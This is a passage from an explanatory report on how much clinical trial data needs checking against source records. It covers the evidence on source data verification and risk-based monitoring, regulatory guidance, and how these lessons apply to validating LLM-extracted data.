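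This comparison can't show what would happen without any SDV, because monitors had verified some of the data for every patient. The final check may also have missed errors that the first one missed. And Andersen and colleagues compared the two groups of patients after the fact, so some of the difference may have another cause.

### Did the corrections change any results?

Tudur Smith and colleagues could measure what checking the data gained because their trial had two versions of the same data. The trial compared treatments for advanced cancer in 533 patients at 75 British hospitals and had relied on automatic checks and statistical review. Towards the end, its managers decided to verify all the important data for every patient. Monitors did this in 2006 and 2007 and entered their findings in a separate database.

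| Result | Without SDV | With full SDV |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths recorded | 469 | 498 |
| Hazard ratio for survival | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Hazard ratio for survival without the cancer growing | 1.29 | 1.30 |
| Tumour shrank or disappeared, control group | 9.8% | 12.4% |
| Tumour shrank or disappeared, new treatment | 21.0% | 19.1% |
| Odds ratio for the tumour shrinking or disappearing | 2.45 | 1.67 |

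In this trial, the difference in survival between patients on the new treatment and the other group fell just short of statistical significance, so a modest change in the data might have made it significant. Source data verification found 29 deaths missing from the original database and corrected the dates of others, two of which were wrong by a year. Yet the p-value only fell from 0.068 to 0.064, still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

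The result barely changed because the errors were spread evenly. Of the 29 missing deaths, 15 were in the control group and 14 in the treatment group. Random errors like these reduce a trial's statistical power only slightly, so Buyse, Squifflet and colleagues argue that trials should spend their money mainly on preventing systematic errors.

The exception was tumour response, which doctors judge from scans. The new treatment's advantage shrank from 11 percentage points to 7 in the verified data, although it remained statistically significant. There were 125 scans that appeared only in the verified data and 35 only in the original. Of the scans in both databases, 13.5% were classified differently.

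It isn't clear which version is more accurate. The monitors may have lacked the medical knowledge to interpret the scans, and they missed four patients whom the original data correctly listed as ineligible. Lane and colleagues had a similar difficulty in their prostate cancer trial, where interpreting the medical records took specialist knowledge. Tudur Smith and colleagues suggest that a system for tracking missing scans and a panel of doctors unaware of each patient's treatment could together have improved the data on this outcome more than SDV.

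They also tested a cheaper way to check deaths by matching patients against the national death register. This found 499 deaths and gave the same hazard ratio of 1.18. They estimated the cost at about £2,000, compared with £21,400 for checking survival data through hospital visits. Neither figure includes the hospitals' own time. This method only works for facts that someone else has recorded independently.

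*Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* (Embleton-Thirsk, Deane and colleagues, 2019) describes a check of data from ICON6, which tested the drug cediranib in women whose ovarian cancer had returned. University researchers had run the trial with limited on-site monitoring. The result was clearly positive, and the drug's manufacturer, AstraZeneca, wanted to use the trial to apply for a licence. Contractors then spent 594 working days at the hospitals, or 1.2 days per patient, comparing forms with medical records, and raised 3,253 queries.

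Before the checks, women on the drug had their cancer progress, or died, at 57% of the rate of women on placebo. The figure was still 57% after the contractors' work and a further check of the database against the forms. The two checks changed the date of progression or death for 34 patients, usually by a few days. Preparing the application was the trial team's main job for two years.

### What SDV cost in I-SPY COVID

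*Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of costs. It covers I-SPY COVID, which tested 11 drug treatments in 1,111 patients with severe Covid-19 at 42 American sites. Monitors could not visit during the pandemic, so the trial relied on getting the data right at the start. Staff filled in a short daily checklist for each patient, and at some hospitals software copied laboratory results and medicines straight from the electronic records. Committees of doctors reviewed the incoming data centrally.

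In 2022, after all the treatment arms had closed, a government funder required extensive source data verification. Monitors checked 340,532 fields from 333 patients, and staff changed 1,234 fields (0.36%). Nine patients' recovery dates moved, by a median of two days. The largest change moved a patient's recovery from day 11 to day 4. The patient had needed less oxygen on days 4 and 5, then got worse until day 11, but two better days in a row met the trial's definition of recovery. No patient moved between the categories of death, recovery and neither, and the trial's conclusions about the drugs stayed the same.

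The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million. That is about eleven minutes per field, including travel, meetings, training monitors and answering their queries. Abbasi and colleagues put the cost at $18 per field checked and $4,862 per error, though dividing $6.1 million by 1,234 errors gives about $4,940. Each corrected recovery date cost about $680,000.

Over the same seven months, source data verification (SDV) led to nine of the 25 changes to the data behind the main outcomes. The other 16 came from routine work by the hospitals and review committees. The committee that reviewed deaths and serious side effects cost less than $50,000 a year in salaries.

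These figures are imprecise and could be too high or too low. The 1,234 changes include every change that staff made to the checked forms during those months, so some had nothing to do with SDV. But the hospitals helped choose which patients the monitors checked, and may have picked those with tidier records. Ten of the 11 drug arms had also closed because a large benefit looked unlikely, and moving a few recovery dates by a couple of days was unlikely to reverse that. The people who ran the trial also wrote the evaluation, and they favour doing less SDV.

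### Events that nobody had reported

One of SDV's main benefits is finding events that were never reported, which percentages of corrected fields don't measure. If nobody reports a patient's fall, the database has no wrong field to correct. A reviewer working from the database can see that a scheduled blood test is missing, but can't tell that a fall is missing.

Sheetz and colleagues estimated how often monitors' visits uncover adverse events, meaning any harm to a patient's health during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. In the median trial, staff entered 7.5% of these events within a day after a monitor verified the relevant patient visit, and 11.8% within a week. For serious adverse events, the figures were 1.7% and 3.6%.

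Staff would have entered some of these events without a visit, for example once a laboratory result arrived, and they entered others more than a week after the visit that prompted the entry. The true share prompted by visits is therefore uncertain, but it may well be several times the 1.1% of data that SDV corrected.

In ICON6, the checks raised the worst recorded grade of high blood pressure for 12% of patients, during chemotherapy and again during the treatment that followed. The scale for grading side effects changed partway through the trial. Under the new version, a single reading of 140 over 90 could count as a moderate side effect, but many doctors still graded patients by whether they needed different treatment. Most of the changes came from readings that were in the medical notes but missing from the trial's forms.

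This systematic error affected all the treatment groups in much the same way. The comparison between them therefore remained valid, but the original data understated how many patients had high blood pressure. Finding the error probably didn't require a full check, because a random sample of 50 patients would have contained about six such cases.

Source data verification (SDV) does not find every unreported event. In the trial described by Tudur Smith and colleagues, it found 36 serious adverse events missing from the original data but did not record 29 that the original data contained.

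I-SPY COVID had less need for source data verification (SDV) to find missing adverse events. Monitors asked for 11 new adverse event reports, but nine of those events were already in the checklists or laboratory data. The other two, a mild heart attack and a case of intestinal bleeding, were new to the database, and the doctors judged neither to be related to the drugs. The daily checklists helped because they made staff answer a question about each common complication.

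Monitors may have found unreported events by reading the records rather than by comparing values. In several of the studies that Hamidi and colleagues reviewed, monitors read the full source, and they might have found the same events without verifying any fields.

### Does SDV prevent fraud?

Poisson's fraud led to tighter monitoring, but comparing forms with records is a poor way to catch someone who falsifies the records, because the data pass whenever the two agree. A monitor might have found his second set of records by chance, but a comparison of two versions of one document at the central office exposed him.

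Other frauds were found in similar ways. Tudur Smith and colleagues describe a European stroke trial in which one site had invented data on 438 patients, which a central review of the data found after on-site monitors had missed it. GAO describes a heart and lung study in which the centre that processed the data questioned one laboratory's results, and investigators found that a technician had reported tests without carrying them out properly.

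Sometimes a match with the source is no evidence that the data are correct. In an eye trial that GAO also describes, monitors found that staff were writing test results on the trial's own sheets and not in the patients' medical records. The rules treated the medical record as the source, so the monitors told the staff to enter the results there too. The sheets and the records would then agree whether or not the results were right.

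Expecting SDV may still deter staff from fraud, such as inventing patients, or make them more careful in general. Studies that verify a trial after it has ended can't measure this effect. I-SPY COVID's low error rate suggests that hospitals can enter data carefully without expecting SDV, but the sponsor was also holding weekly calls with them and reviewing their data.

The trial that Tudur Smith and colleagues studied did not pay hospitals for each patient they enrolled, and the researchers saw no obvious incentive for fraud. Commercial trials often pay well, so the result may not apply to them. Measuring the deterrent effect of full checking would require assigning some hospitals to expect it and others not to. Hamidi and colleagues found only two studies that examined whether source data verification (SDV) improved a trial's quality over time. Any deterrent effect has no obvious counterpart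 for an LLM, which is not paid to enrol patients.

### Trials with clean data

Most of these trials had other safeguards before SDV began. Hamidi and colleagues point out that two studies finding no effect on results had examined data that were already fairly clean, because staff had resolved automatic queries or had recorded the data on structured worksheets from the start. But a study of HIV patients that had few earlier checks on its data found that the errors SDV uncovered would have affected its results.

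The error rates in the closed trials are far below the 6.57% that Garza and colleagues calculated for people copying facts from medical records. The trials' data may have been much cleaner, or SDV may have missed many of the errors. Either would produce a low count of corrections, and Hamidi and colleagues found no study that had measured SDV's accuracy against the truth.

The case against checking everything depends heavily on how common errors are. In I-SPY COVID, monitors checked 276 fields for each one that staff changed. At a minute per field, that is more than four and a half hours per error. If GPT-5.2 got 11% to 15% of the 10,000 values in the 200-paper table wrong or incomplete, a researcher checking at the same speed would come across such a value about every seven to nine minutes.

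The trials' results also held up despite errors because the errors fell about equally on the groups being compared. An LLM's errors may be less evenly spread. If it tends to take the wrong number from papers that report results in a particular format, and those papers mostly tested one treatment, its errors will make that treatment look better or worse than it is.

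## Does risk-based monitoring protect trials as well as full checking?

Risk-based monitoring concentrates a trial's checks on the data, sites and procedures where mistakes would do the most harm. In the largest comparison with full SDV, auditors found serious problems about as often under risk-based monitoring, which used less than half the resources. A smaller study could not confirm that result. Serious problems were common under both approaches, and risk-based monitoring seems more likely to miss isolated events, such as an unreported hospital stay.

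### How risk-based monitoring works

Before a trial starts, its managers decide which data are critical. In HASTA, a German trial of two ways to close a temporary opening in the bowel, the critical data were consent, eligibility, the operation performed, the trial's outcomes and serious adverse events, according to *Hand-suture versus stapling for closure of loop ileostomy*.

The managers then rate the trial's risk. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, use three classes. A trial is low-risk if its treatment is no more dangerous than ordinary care, its procedures are simple, its main outcome is easy to measure and there are no other warning signs. It is high-risk if the treatment is much more dangerous, or somewhat more dangerous and there are other warning signs. The remaining trials are intermediate. After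 the first one or two patients have joined an intermediate trial at a site, a monitor visits and judges whether the site has noticeable problems, then repeats this judgement every year.

| | Low risk | Intermediate risk, site without problems | Intermediate risk, site with problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to each site | One | Usually at least one a year | Usually at least three a year |
| Patient exists and gave consent | Every patient | Every patient | Every patient |
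| Other critical data | At least 20% of patients | At least 20% of patients | At least 50% of patients |
| Remaining data | None | One patient | One patient |

The monitor checks everything for one patient to look for systematic errors, which will probably appear in any patient's data.

Meanwhile, staff at the trial's headquarters look for odd patterns in the data arriving from all the sites, which is called central monitoring. They may set triggers, which are thresholds that count towards a decision to visit a site. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, give examples from three British cancer trials:

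- The site has returned less than 80% of the forms due, and more than 20 are outstanding.
- More than 5% of its data items are missing or in question.
- More than half of those items have been unresolved for over three months.
- Its rate of serious adverse events is unusually high or unusually low.
- Staff gave a treatment when the patient's test results were outside the permitted range.

An unusually low rate of adverse events is a warning sign because staff may be failing to report them. The trial teams could also add a trigger for a general concern, such as a worrying phone call. They met every few months to review the scores and choose sites to visit.

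Central monitoring is now routine in British universities. *Monitoring in practice* (Love, Yorke-Edwards and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the units that run academic trials and found that 36 of 37 used central monitoring to guide, target or supplement their site visits.

The researcher with 200 papers could do much the same by checking the eight critical fields in every paper, checking all 50 fields in a few papers, and scanning each column for oddities, such as the same answer in nearly every row.

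### ADAMON: risk-based monitoring against full SDV

Brosteanu and colleagues tested their scheme in the ADAMON study, which randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to risk-based monitoring or to frequent visits with SDV of all data for every patient. They assigned whole sites because a monitor who finds a problem retrains the staff, which affects all the patients there.

Independent auditors then examined the files of 1,618 patients at 156 of the sites, spending an average of 2.6 hours per patient. They were not told how each site had been monitored. They looked for major violations in five areas: consent, eligibility, treatment, measurement of outcomes and reporting of serious adverse events. They did not count problems that the monitors had already corrected.

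The auditors found at least one major problem for 64.2% of patients at the fully monitored sites and 59.2% at the sites with risk-based monitoring. These figures pool trials with very different rates, so Brosteanu and colleagues compared the two approaches within each trial and then combined the results. The difference was close to zero. Full monitoring took 2.7 times as much on-site time.

No study can prove that two methods are exactly equal, because chance always leaves some uncertainty. Researchers therefore decide in advance how much worse the cheaper method could be and still be acceptable, a limit called the non-inferiority margin. After the study, they calculate a confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well. If the worst difference in that range is smaller than the margin, they call the cheaper method non-inferior. If the range extends past the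 margin, the study is inconclusive.

ADAMON's margin applied to the odds of a major problem, meaning the number of patients with one divided by the number without. Brosteanu and colleagues set the margin at 0.60 on a logarithmic scale, so the odds under risk-based monitoring could be up to e^0.60 = 1.82 times the odds under full monitoring. They had expected major problems in about 7% of patients under full monitoring, so the margin allowed up to about 12% under risk-based monitoring.

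The measured difference was −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.40 to 0.33. The upper limit is well below the margin of 0.60, so risk-based monitoring passed. But the margin was looser than planned because problems were about nine times as common as expected. It would have allowed a rise from 64% to about 77%, which many sponsors would not accept. The confidence interval is more reassuring, since its upper limit corresponds to a rise to about 71%.

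### Why both groups had so many problems

Most of the problems the auditors counted were hard for any monitor to correct. For example, a monitor who discovers a missed blood test months later can't obtain the result it would have given. In 227 cases, staff had ignored a rule for adjusting treatment. In another 166, they had missed or delayed the test that would have shown whether an adjustment was necessary.

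Other problems were less serious than the label "major" suggests. Of 292 problems with consent, 180 were about the date beside the patient's signature, and the auditors found no evidence that anyone had joined a trial without knowing it. Brosteanu and colleagues attribute many of the findings to trial protocols that were needlessly complicated or conflicted with hospitals' usual practice.

This weakens ADAMON as a test of checking. If monitoring can barely affect the outcome that auditors measure, two approaches will look alike even if one corrects far more of the correctable errors. ADAMON also had no unmonitored sites, so it can't show how much either approach achieved. Brosteanu and colleagues saw no sign that monitoring prevented problems, since patients who joined a site later did not consistently have fewer than earlier patients.

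Monitoring helped with consent, the only area where the researchers could match monitors' reports to the audits. Of the consent problems that monitors had reported, 69% no longer appeared when auditors checked, and the share was similar in both groups.

ADAMON more clearly supports checking a sample to learn how common problems are. Monitors checked less than half as many patients under risk-based monitoring as under full monitoring, but reported problems for a similar share of those they checked (64.1% compared with 62.0%).

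### OPTIMON and START

Researchers in a French study, OPTIMON, investigated the same question as those in ADAMON and got a less favourable result. They had not published a full report when Klatte led a review of monitoring methods for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, so the review is the main source for OPTIMON's results. The researchers randomly assigned 83 sites in 22 studies to full or risk-based monitoring. They planned to include 1,800 patients, according to Veeva's *Optimisation of monitoring for clinical research studies*, but could analyse only 759.

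In OPTIMON, major problems remained for 40% of patients under risk-based monitoring and 34% under full monitoring. After adjustment, the relative difference was 8% in favour of full monitoring, with an upper confidence limit of 22%. That limit exceeded the 11% margin, so the trial did not show that risk-based monitoring was non-inferior. It also did not show that risk-based monitoring was worse than the margin allowed, because the 8% estimate was within the margin.

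The largest gap was in eligibility, where 12% of patients had a major problem under risk-based monitoring, compared with 6% under full monitoring. Klatte suggests that this is because confirming eligibility usually means checking a lot of the patient's record. Risk-based monitoring did better on consent, with problems for 7% of patients, compared with 10% under full monitoring. Staff in the risk-based group checked consent forms remotely, using a redesigned form and a set procedure.

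The START trial of HIV treatment included a test of whether site visits were worth adding to other checks. All 196 sites, in 34 countries, had central monitoring, and site staff checked data against the medical records twice a year. Researchers randomly assigned some sites to also receive an annual visit from outside monitors.

Monitoring found major problems for 6.4% of the patients at sites with visits and 3.8% at the others. A higher figure is better here because START counted the problems that monitoring found, whereas ADAMON counted those that remained afterwards. Nobody audited the START sites later, so the number of problems missed in each group is unknown. The visits uncovered more ineligible patients (12 against one) and more medical events that staff had reported over six months late.

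The visits cost about $2 million, 39% of it for travel. By a rough calculation, they found problems for about 55 more patients, at more than $35,000 each. Wyman Engen (2020) reports no cases of fraud and concludes that the visits had limited value for the trial.

### Do triggers identify the sites with problems?

If triggers worked well, a sponsor could visit only the sites that set them off. Stenning and colleagues tested whether they do in the TEMPER study, using the three cancer trials whose triggers are listed above. Each time a trial team chose a site to visit because of its triggers, the researchers also picked a site with a low trigger score but a similar number of patients and a similar start date. Monitors visited both, usually within four weeks of each other.

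| Sites with at least one new finding | High trigger score (42 visits) | Low trigger score (42 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Any major or critical finding | 88% | 81% |
| The same, leaving out repeat consent | 86% | 60% |
| A critical finding | 36% | 19% |

The main result, in the first row, was disappointing. The seven-point difference could easily be due to chance, and a sponsor who skipped the low-scoring sites would have missed serious problems at four out of five of them.

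The second row leaves out findings that staff were slow to get patients to sign a new consent form after the trial's information changed. These made up about half of all findings and often concerned small changes to the list of side effects. A committee that did not know which sites had high scores recommended this analysis before anyone had seen the results. The gap of 26 points is probably real, but 60% of the sites with few warning signs still had serious problems, which is a lot.

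Individual triggers predicted little. Slow answers to queries, protocol breaches and the team's general concern were modestly associated with problems at the site. Two common triggers, enrolling many patients and returning forms late, had no clear predictive value. Sites where the research nurse handled more of the trial's tasks had fewer serious findings, but the triggers did not measure the nurse's share of tasks.

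A smaller test was more encouraging. *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (2015) describes a large international trial that used statistical analysis of its central data to pick out suspicious sites. Monitors found major problems at 11 of the 12 sites chosen this way, but at only two of nine other sites that regional staff had picked as potentially problematic. With only 21 sites in a single trial, the true difference could be much smaller.

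### Fewer errors in the critical data

ADAMON, OPTIMON and TEMPER counted patients or sites with problems. A later study led by Andersen, *Impact of monitoring approaches on data quality in clinical trials* (2023), counted fields with errors, which is more relevant to how much extracted data to check. After four trials had ended, checkers compared about two million fields with their sources.

| Data | Error rate, classic monitoring | Error rate, risk-based monitoring |
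|---|---|---|
| All fields | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| Critical data on whether the drug worked | 0.28% | 0.15% |
| Critical data on safety | 0.67% | 0.49% |

Risk-based monitoring would leave three more errors than full checking per 10,000 fields overall, but 13 fewer per 10,000 critical fields on the drug's effect. One would expect this from monitors who spend their time on critical data, although the safety difference could be due to chance.

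The comparison is weak, however. All four trials ran at the same three Danish sites, but only one used risk-based monitoring, and the methods were not assigned at random, so some of the difference may come from the trials themselves. According to *Research Design and Context Detail for Included Quantitative Articles*, an appendix to the review by Hamidi and colleagues, "classic" monitoring was also partial, as in Andersen's earlier study. Monitors verified all the data only for a quarter of patients and for the first ten at each site.

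Checking fewer fields does not always save money. In MONITORING, a French study that Klatte also reviewed, monitors checked the same forms for 126 patients in two ways. Checking only the critical data took 140 hours, against 317 for everything. But errors the monitors had skipped led to 587 more queries later, which took an estimated 294 hours to resolve. The lighter method cost about €3,000 more overall. Klatte notes that staff were new to it and might become more efficient.

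### What the Cochrane review concluded

Klatte's 2021 review found only eight studies that had compared monitoring methods while the trials were running. Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* gives the results and how certain the reviewers were of them.

| Comparison | Studies | Result | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based or full monitoring | 2 | Risk of a remaining serious problem 1.03 times as high with risk-based monitoring (0.81 to 1.33) | Moderate |
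| Triggered or untriggered visits | 2 | Serious findings 1.83 times as likely at triggered visits (0.51 to 6.55) | Low |
| Central and local checks, with or without annual visits | 1 | Problems found for 6.4% of patients with visits, 3.8% without | Moderate |
| Full SDV, or SDV of critical data or by remote access | 2 | Little difference | Low or very low |
| A visit to every site at the start, or only on request | 1 | No difference in recruitment | Very low |

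The first row combines ADAMON and OPTIMON. The range in brackets means that risk-based monitoring could leave between 19% fewer and 33% more patients with serious problems. The reviewers are moderately certain that it is not inferior, but Klatte adds that formally demonstrating this would require more studies.

### Rare events and other reasons for caution

A light check usually finds mistakes that staff repeat but often misses isolated ones. If a monitor checks 20% of patients, they will almost certainly notice a form that staff always misread, but a single unreported hospital stay has an 80% chance of being in a record they don't check.

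ADAMON provides some evidence that full monitoring got more serious adverse events reported late instead of never. Staff reported events late or not at all about equally often under full and risk-based monitoring. Of those events, 18% were still unreported at the fully monitored sites and 31% at the others, or roughly three and six unreported events per 100 audited patients.

Average error rates can hide missing deaths. The appendix to Hamidi and colleagues' review describes a registry of operations for congenital heart defects, covering 1,703 patients at five European sites. Verified and unverified data did not differ significantly overall, but seven deaths were missing from the unverified data.

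A trial's risk class may also be a poor guide to where errors are. Von Niederhäusern, Orleth and colleagues (2017), in *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, studied 43 projects that a Swiss university hospital had monitored with a version of the ADAMON scheme. Judging by eye from charts, they found that high-risk projects tended to have fewer problems, while those with inexperienced staff or no electronic database had more. The scheme mainly rates how much harm an error could do, not how likely errors are. In interviews, the hospital's monitors worried that infrequent visits would miss systematic errors too.

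ADAMON also provides no evidence on high-risk trials. Brosteanu and colleagues excluded them because their scheme requires almost as much monitoring for those trials as the traditional approach does.

Supporters of risk-based monitoring can answer some of these objections. Sponsors don't have to rely on sampling for rare and important events. They can name deaths and serious adverse events as critical data and check them for every patient. Full checking also misses some events, including the 18% in ADAMON. Outside records may work better, as Tudur Smith and colleagues found when they matched patients against a death register.

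TEMPER's findings offer further support. Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings*, reviewed all 312 major and critical findings and proposed ways to prevent each one or detect it without a visit. They then asked trial staff which proposals were feasible, and concluded that feasible measures could deal with 306 of the findings (98%). For example, a simple log of who had signed the new consent form would have addressed about half.

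Cragg and colleagues call this a best case. Only 87 of the 450 people they asked replied, and running all the measures at once would be expensive. The measures were also weakest on unreported events. Monitors found 25 of these, along with 12 unreported trial outcomes, while checking the records of only about four patients per visit. The proposals that would have caught the most unreported events needed access to hospitals' electronic records or national databases. Staff thought these proposals were unworkable or were unsure about them, partly because of privacy.

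A researcher checking data from published papers has no travel costs or trouble getting access, because the sources are already on the computer. A lighter check saves only reading time, so opening all 200 papers to look for missing experiments is much easier to justify than sending monitors to 200 hospitals.

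## What do regulators and research bodies accept?

Drug regulators in the United States and the European Union accept trial data that a sponsor has only partly checked. They have encouraged partial checking since 2013, and the current international guideline allows monitors to check samples as long as the most important data match their sources. It does not set a percentage of fields to check or a maximum error rate. The rules on AI extraction are newer, and several are still drafts.

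### Trial rules from 2013 to E6(R3)

Many companies misread E6, a 1996 guideline, as a call for full checking. It was issued by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance that encouraged risk-based monitoring, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published a similar paper. In November 2016 ICH adopted a revised guideline, E6(R2), which made risk-based methods part of the international standard.

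Duke-Margolis' *Improving the Implementation of Risk-Based Monitoring Approaches of Clinical Investigations* (2019) summarises a workshop that Duke University held with the FDA's support. FDA staff there warned that some companies thought they had adopted risk-based monitoring when, in the agency's view, they had not. In risk-based monitoring, the sponsor first has to work out what could go wrong in that particular trial and then choose checks to match. Checking remotely or making fewer site visits is not enough to make monitoring risk-based.

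ICH's regulators approved the next version, E6(R3), in January 2025. It covers drug trials whose results a company intends to submit to regulators. According to EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the principles and the main annex took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025. A second annex, on topics such as the use of data from ordinary medical care, takes effect on 15 January 2027.

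Under section 3.11.4.5.4 of E6(R3), monitors may check a trial's data against the source records "on the basis of using samples". The sample size "may need adjustment based on previous monitoring results" or other signs of poor data. But monitors should verify that "data of higher criticality" are "consistent with the source". They should also look for missing values, outliers and data that vary less than expected.

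In a trial with 500 patients, for example, monitors might check the date of death for everyone and the other fields for 50 patients. If they found many errors from one hospital, they would check more patients there.

The sponsor decides which data are more critical and lists them in its monitoring plan. The section does not specify whether monitors must verify those data for every patient or may sample them too. Verifying them for every patient is the safer reading, although the ADAMON scheme, which predates E6(R3), only sampled most of the critical data.

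E6(R3) does not apply to tables compiled from published papers, but the researcher with 200 papers could follow the same plan. They would check every critical value and a random sample of the rest, then enlarge the sample if it contained many errors.

The guideline also tells sponsors to set acceptable ranges in advance for the most important risks, where relevant. If a trial goes outside a range, the sponsor should look for a systemic cause and describe the problem in the trial's final report. The newborn study's limit on discrepancies worked similarly. E6(R3) lets the sponsor choose the limit.

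Sponsors can even do without site visits in some trials. Under E6(R3), central monitoring can supplement visits, reduce their number or replace them.

### Why companies kept checking everything

Companies were slow to use this freedom. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, only 20% of the industry had adopted reduced SDV and 16% central monitoring, according to figures that Hamidi and colleagues cite. Figures presented at the 2019 workshop were higher. A trade group of contract research organisations, the firms that run trials for sponsors, reported that 61% of the trials its members started in 2018 included technology for risk-based monitoring, up from 18% in 2016. TransCelerate, a group of drug companies, found that only one of 18 members still required full SDV.

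These figures measure different things. A trial can include the technology without its monitors checking any less, and a company that no longer requires full SDV may still do it in most of its trials. One workshop participant said smaller sponsors still commonly verified everything.

Contracts were part of the problem because sponsors and contract research organisations used the amount of SDV to measure work, judge hospitals and set prices. Contractors traditionally bid a fixed price for a fixed set of services, which is hard to do if the amount of checking depends on what the monitors find. People at the workshop suggested pricing each monitoring action separately.

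Some companies also added new methods without dropping the old ones, which raised their costs. Speakers called these "Christmas tree monitoring plans". One contract research organisation found that it had to set up central statistical checks before cutting SDV, because cutting SDV alone would not improve the data. In a 2016 survey, hospitals reported that risk-based monitoring had increased their workload and costs without changing data quality or patient safety.

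Companies held back because they feared regulators, even though the FDA and EMA were encouraging the change. Some worried that regulators elsewhere, such as in Asia, had different expectations, and few wanted to go first. Senior managers often accepted the idea while the teams running the trials resisted it, and some data managers still believed that reviewing everything was the best way to reduce risk.

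Companies also had good reasons to be cautious. They could not calculate what they would lose by doing less SDV, and Hamidi and colleagues think this probably slowed the change. The EMA had asked for evidence that other monitoring methods were not inferior to the traditional one. The ADAMON trial provided some in 2017, but the OPTIMON trial did not confirm it.

Some of the workshop's panellists went further than the regulators and thought that doing no SDV might be acceptable in certain trials. A software company suggested that SDV may be redundant when monitors already read the medical records. Other participants thought SDV was useful only where copying errors are likely and would affect a critical outcome.

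The critical fields in an LLM's table often meet both conditions, so the same argument favours checking them.

### Data extracted from medical records

Some drug studies use data that doctors recorded during ordinary care, much of it in free text such as doctors' notes. FDA's guidance *Real-World Data* (July 2024) explains how the agency wants sponsors to validate such data. It applies to studies that use electronic health records or insurance claims to support a decision about a drug's safety or effectiveness.

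The FDA describes three ways to validate a variable, such as whether a patient had a heart attack:

- Complete verification, in which checkers establish the right value for every patient, for example by reading the medical records.
- Verification of all the positives (the patients whom the extraction method identified as having had a heart attack) or all the negatives (everyone else).
- Measuring how accurate the method is, either in a sample of the study's own patients or in an earlier study.

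Suppose an LLM searches the records of 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have had a heart attack. It flags 480 patients and is right about 450, so it has raised 30 false alarms and missed 50 heart attacks. The table shows what each approach would correct if the checkers made no mistakes.

| Approach | Patients checked | False alarms corrected | Missed heart attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete verification | 10,000 | 30 | 50 |
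| All positives | 480 | 30 | 0 |
| All negatives | 9,520 | 0 | 50 |
| Random sample | 500 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |

Checking the positives takes little work and removes every false alarm, but it can't find omissions. The random sample gives an estimate of both kinds of error, but the estimate is rough here because only about 25 of the 500 sampled patients would have had a heart attack. The FDA recommends a sample that is large enough and representative, and accepts random or stratified sampling. In a stratified sample, checkers draw from separate groups, so they could include more of the patients whom the LLM flagged.

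The FDA calls complete verification the most rigorous approach but accepts that it may be impractical, for example in a very large study. How much checking a sponsor needs depends on how certain the result must be and how errors would affect it. A study estimating the size of a drug's effect needs accurate data on its key variables. A study can tolerate more errors if it is looking for early signs of a side effect or if the expected effect is very large.

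Sponsors should also consider whether errors are more common in one treatment group than another. The FDA recommends calculating how far the likely errors could shift the result. A sponsor can do this before a study to see whether the data are good enough, or afterwards to help interpret the findings.

Complete verification in this sense applies to one variable at a time. A sponsor could verify every patient's heart attack status but only a sample of the smoking data.

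A sponsor can rely on an earlier test of its extraction method, but the FDA wants that test, if possible, to have used the same data source and similar patients. This matters because a method can do well on one set of documents and badly on another, as Kataoka and colleagues' batch method did.

For AI extraction, the FDA wants the study protocol to describe the algorithm's assumptions and settings, the data its developers used to build it, whether experts supervised that process, and how the sponsor measured its accuracy. The sponsor should also document how AI extraction affects the quality of the data. A sponsor using a commercial LLM usually doesn't know what data the developer trained it on, so providing all these details is difficult. The sponsor can at least record the model version, the prompt and the results of its own checks.

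The FDA also wrote that these extraction methods need significant human curation and decision-making. LLMs have improved a great deal since July 2024, but the guidance still describes the agency's expectations.

### AI rules that are still drafts

The FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) proposes a seven-step process for establishing whether an AI model's output is credible for a specific "context of use", according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The context of use is the particular job the model does in a study. The amount of evidence needed depends on the model's risk, which rises with the weight its output carries in a decision and the harm a wrong decision could do.

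An LLM that extracts a trial's main outcome from medical records, with no other evidence to compare it with, would therefore need more testing than one that extracts patients' postcodes. According to another law firm, Hogan Lovells, the draft excludes AI that only makes a company's work more efficient and doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. The draft would usually cover AI that extracts data for a study's results.

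The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a page from the FDA's drug centre. The page also lists ten guiding principles on AI that the FDA and EMA published together in January 2026. The draft's future is uncertain because the FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer have both left (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*), though the acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority. Under an executive order, US agencies now write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026), which may affect searches for the final version.

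The EU has proposed stricter rules for AI in drug manufacturing as Annex 22 of its guide to good manufacturing practice. The European Commission consulted on a draft from July to October 2025. Under the draft, generative AI and LLMs should not be used in critical manufacturing applications, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. The draft did not rule out LLMs in non-critical applications, as European Pharmaceutical Review notes.

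An LLM that reads temperatures from a factory's records to help decide whether a batch of medicine is safe to sell would probably count as critical. Checking more of its output would not make that use acceptable under the draft.

EMA is now reconsidering this position. Companies that responded to the consultation supported allowing generative AI, and the agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to hear experts' views on safeguards and risk-based approaches. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a software company's guide updated on 19 October, still treated the text as a consultation draft. EMA's inspectors aimed to give the Commission a final version in the last quarter of 2026, according to the software company Scilife.

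Annex 22 covers manufacturing, so it would not apply to data from clinical trials or research papers. EMA was still preparing its guidance on AI in clinical development in June 2026, according to notes it published from a meeting with industry (EMA, 2026).

### What evidence-review bodies expect

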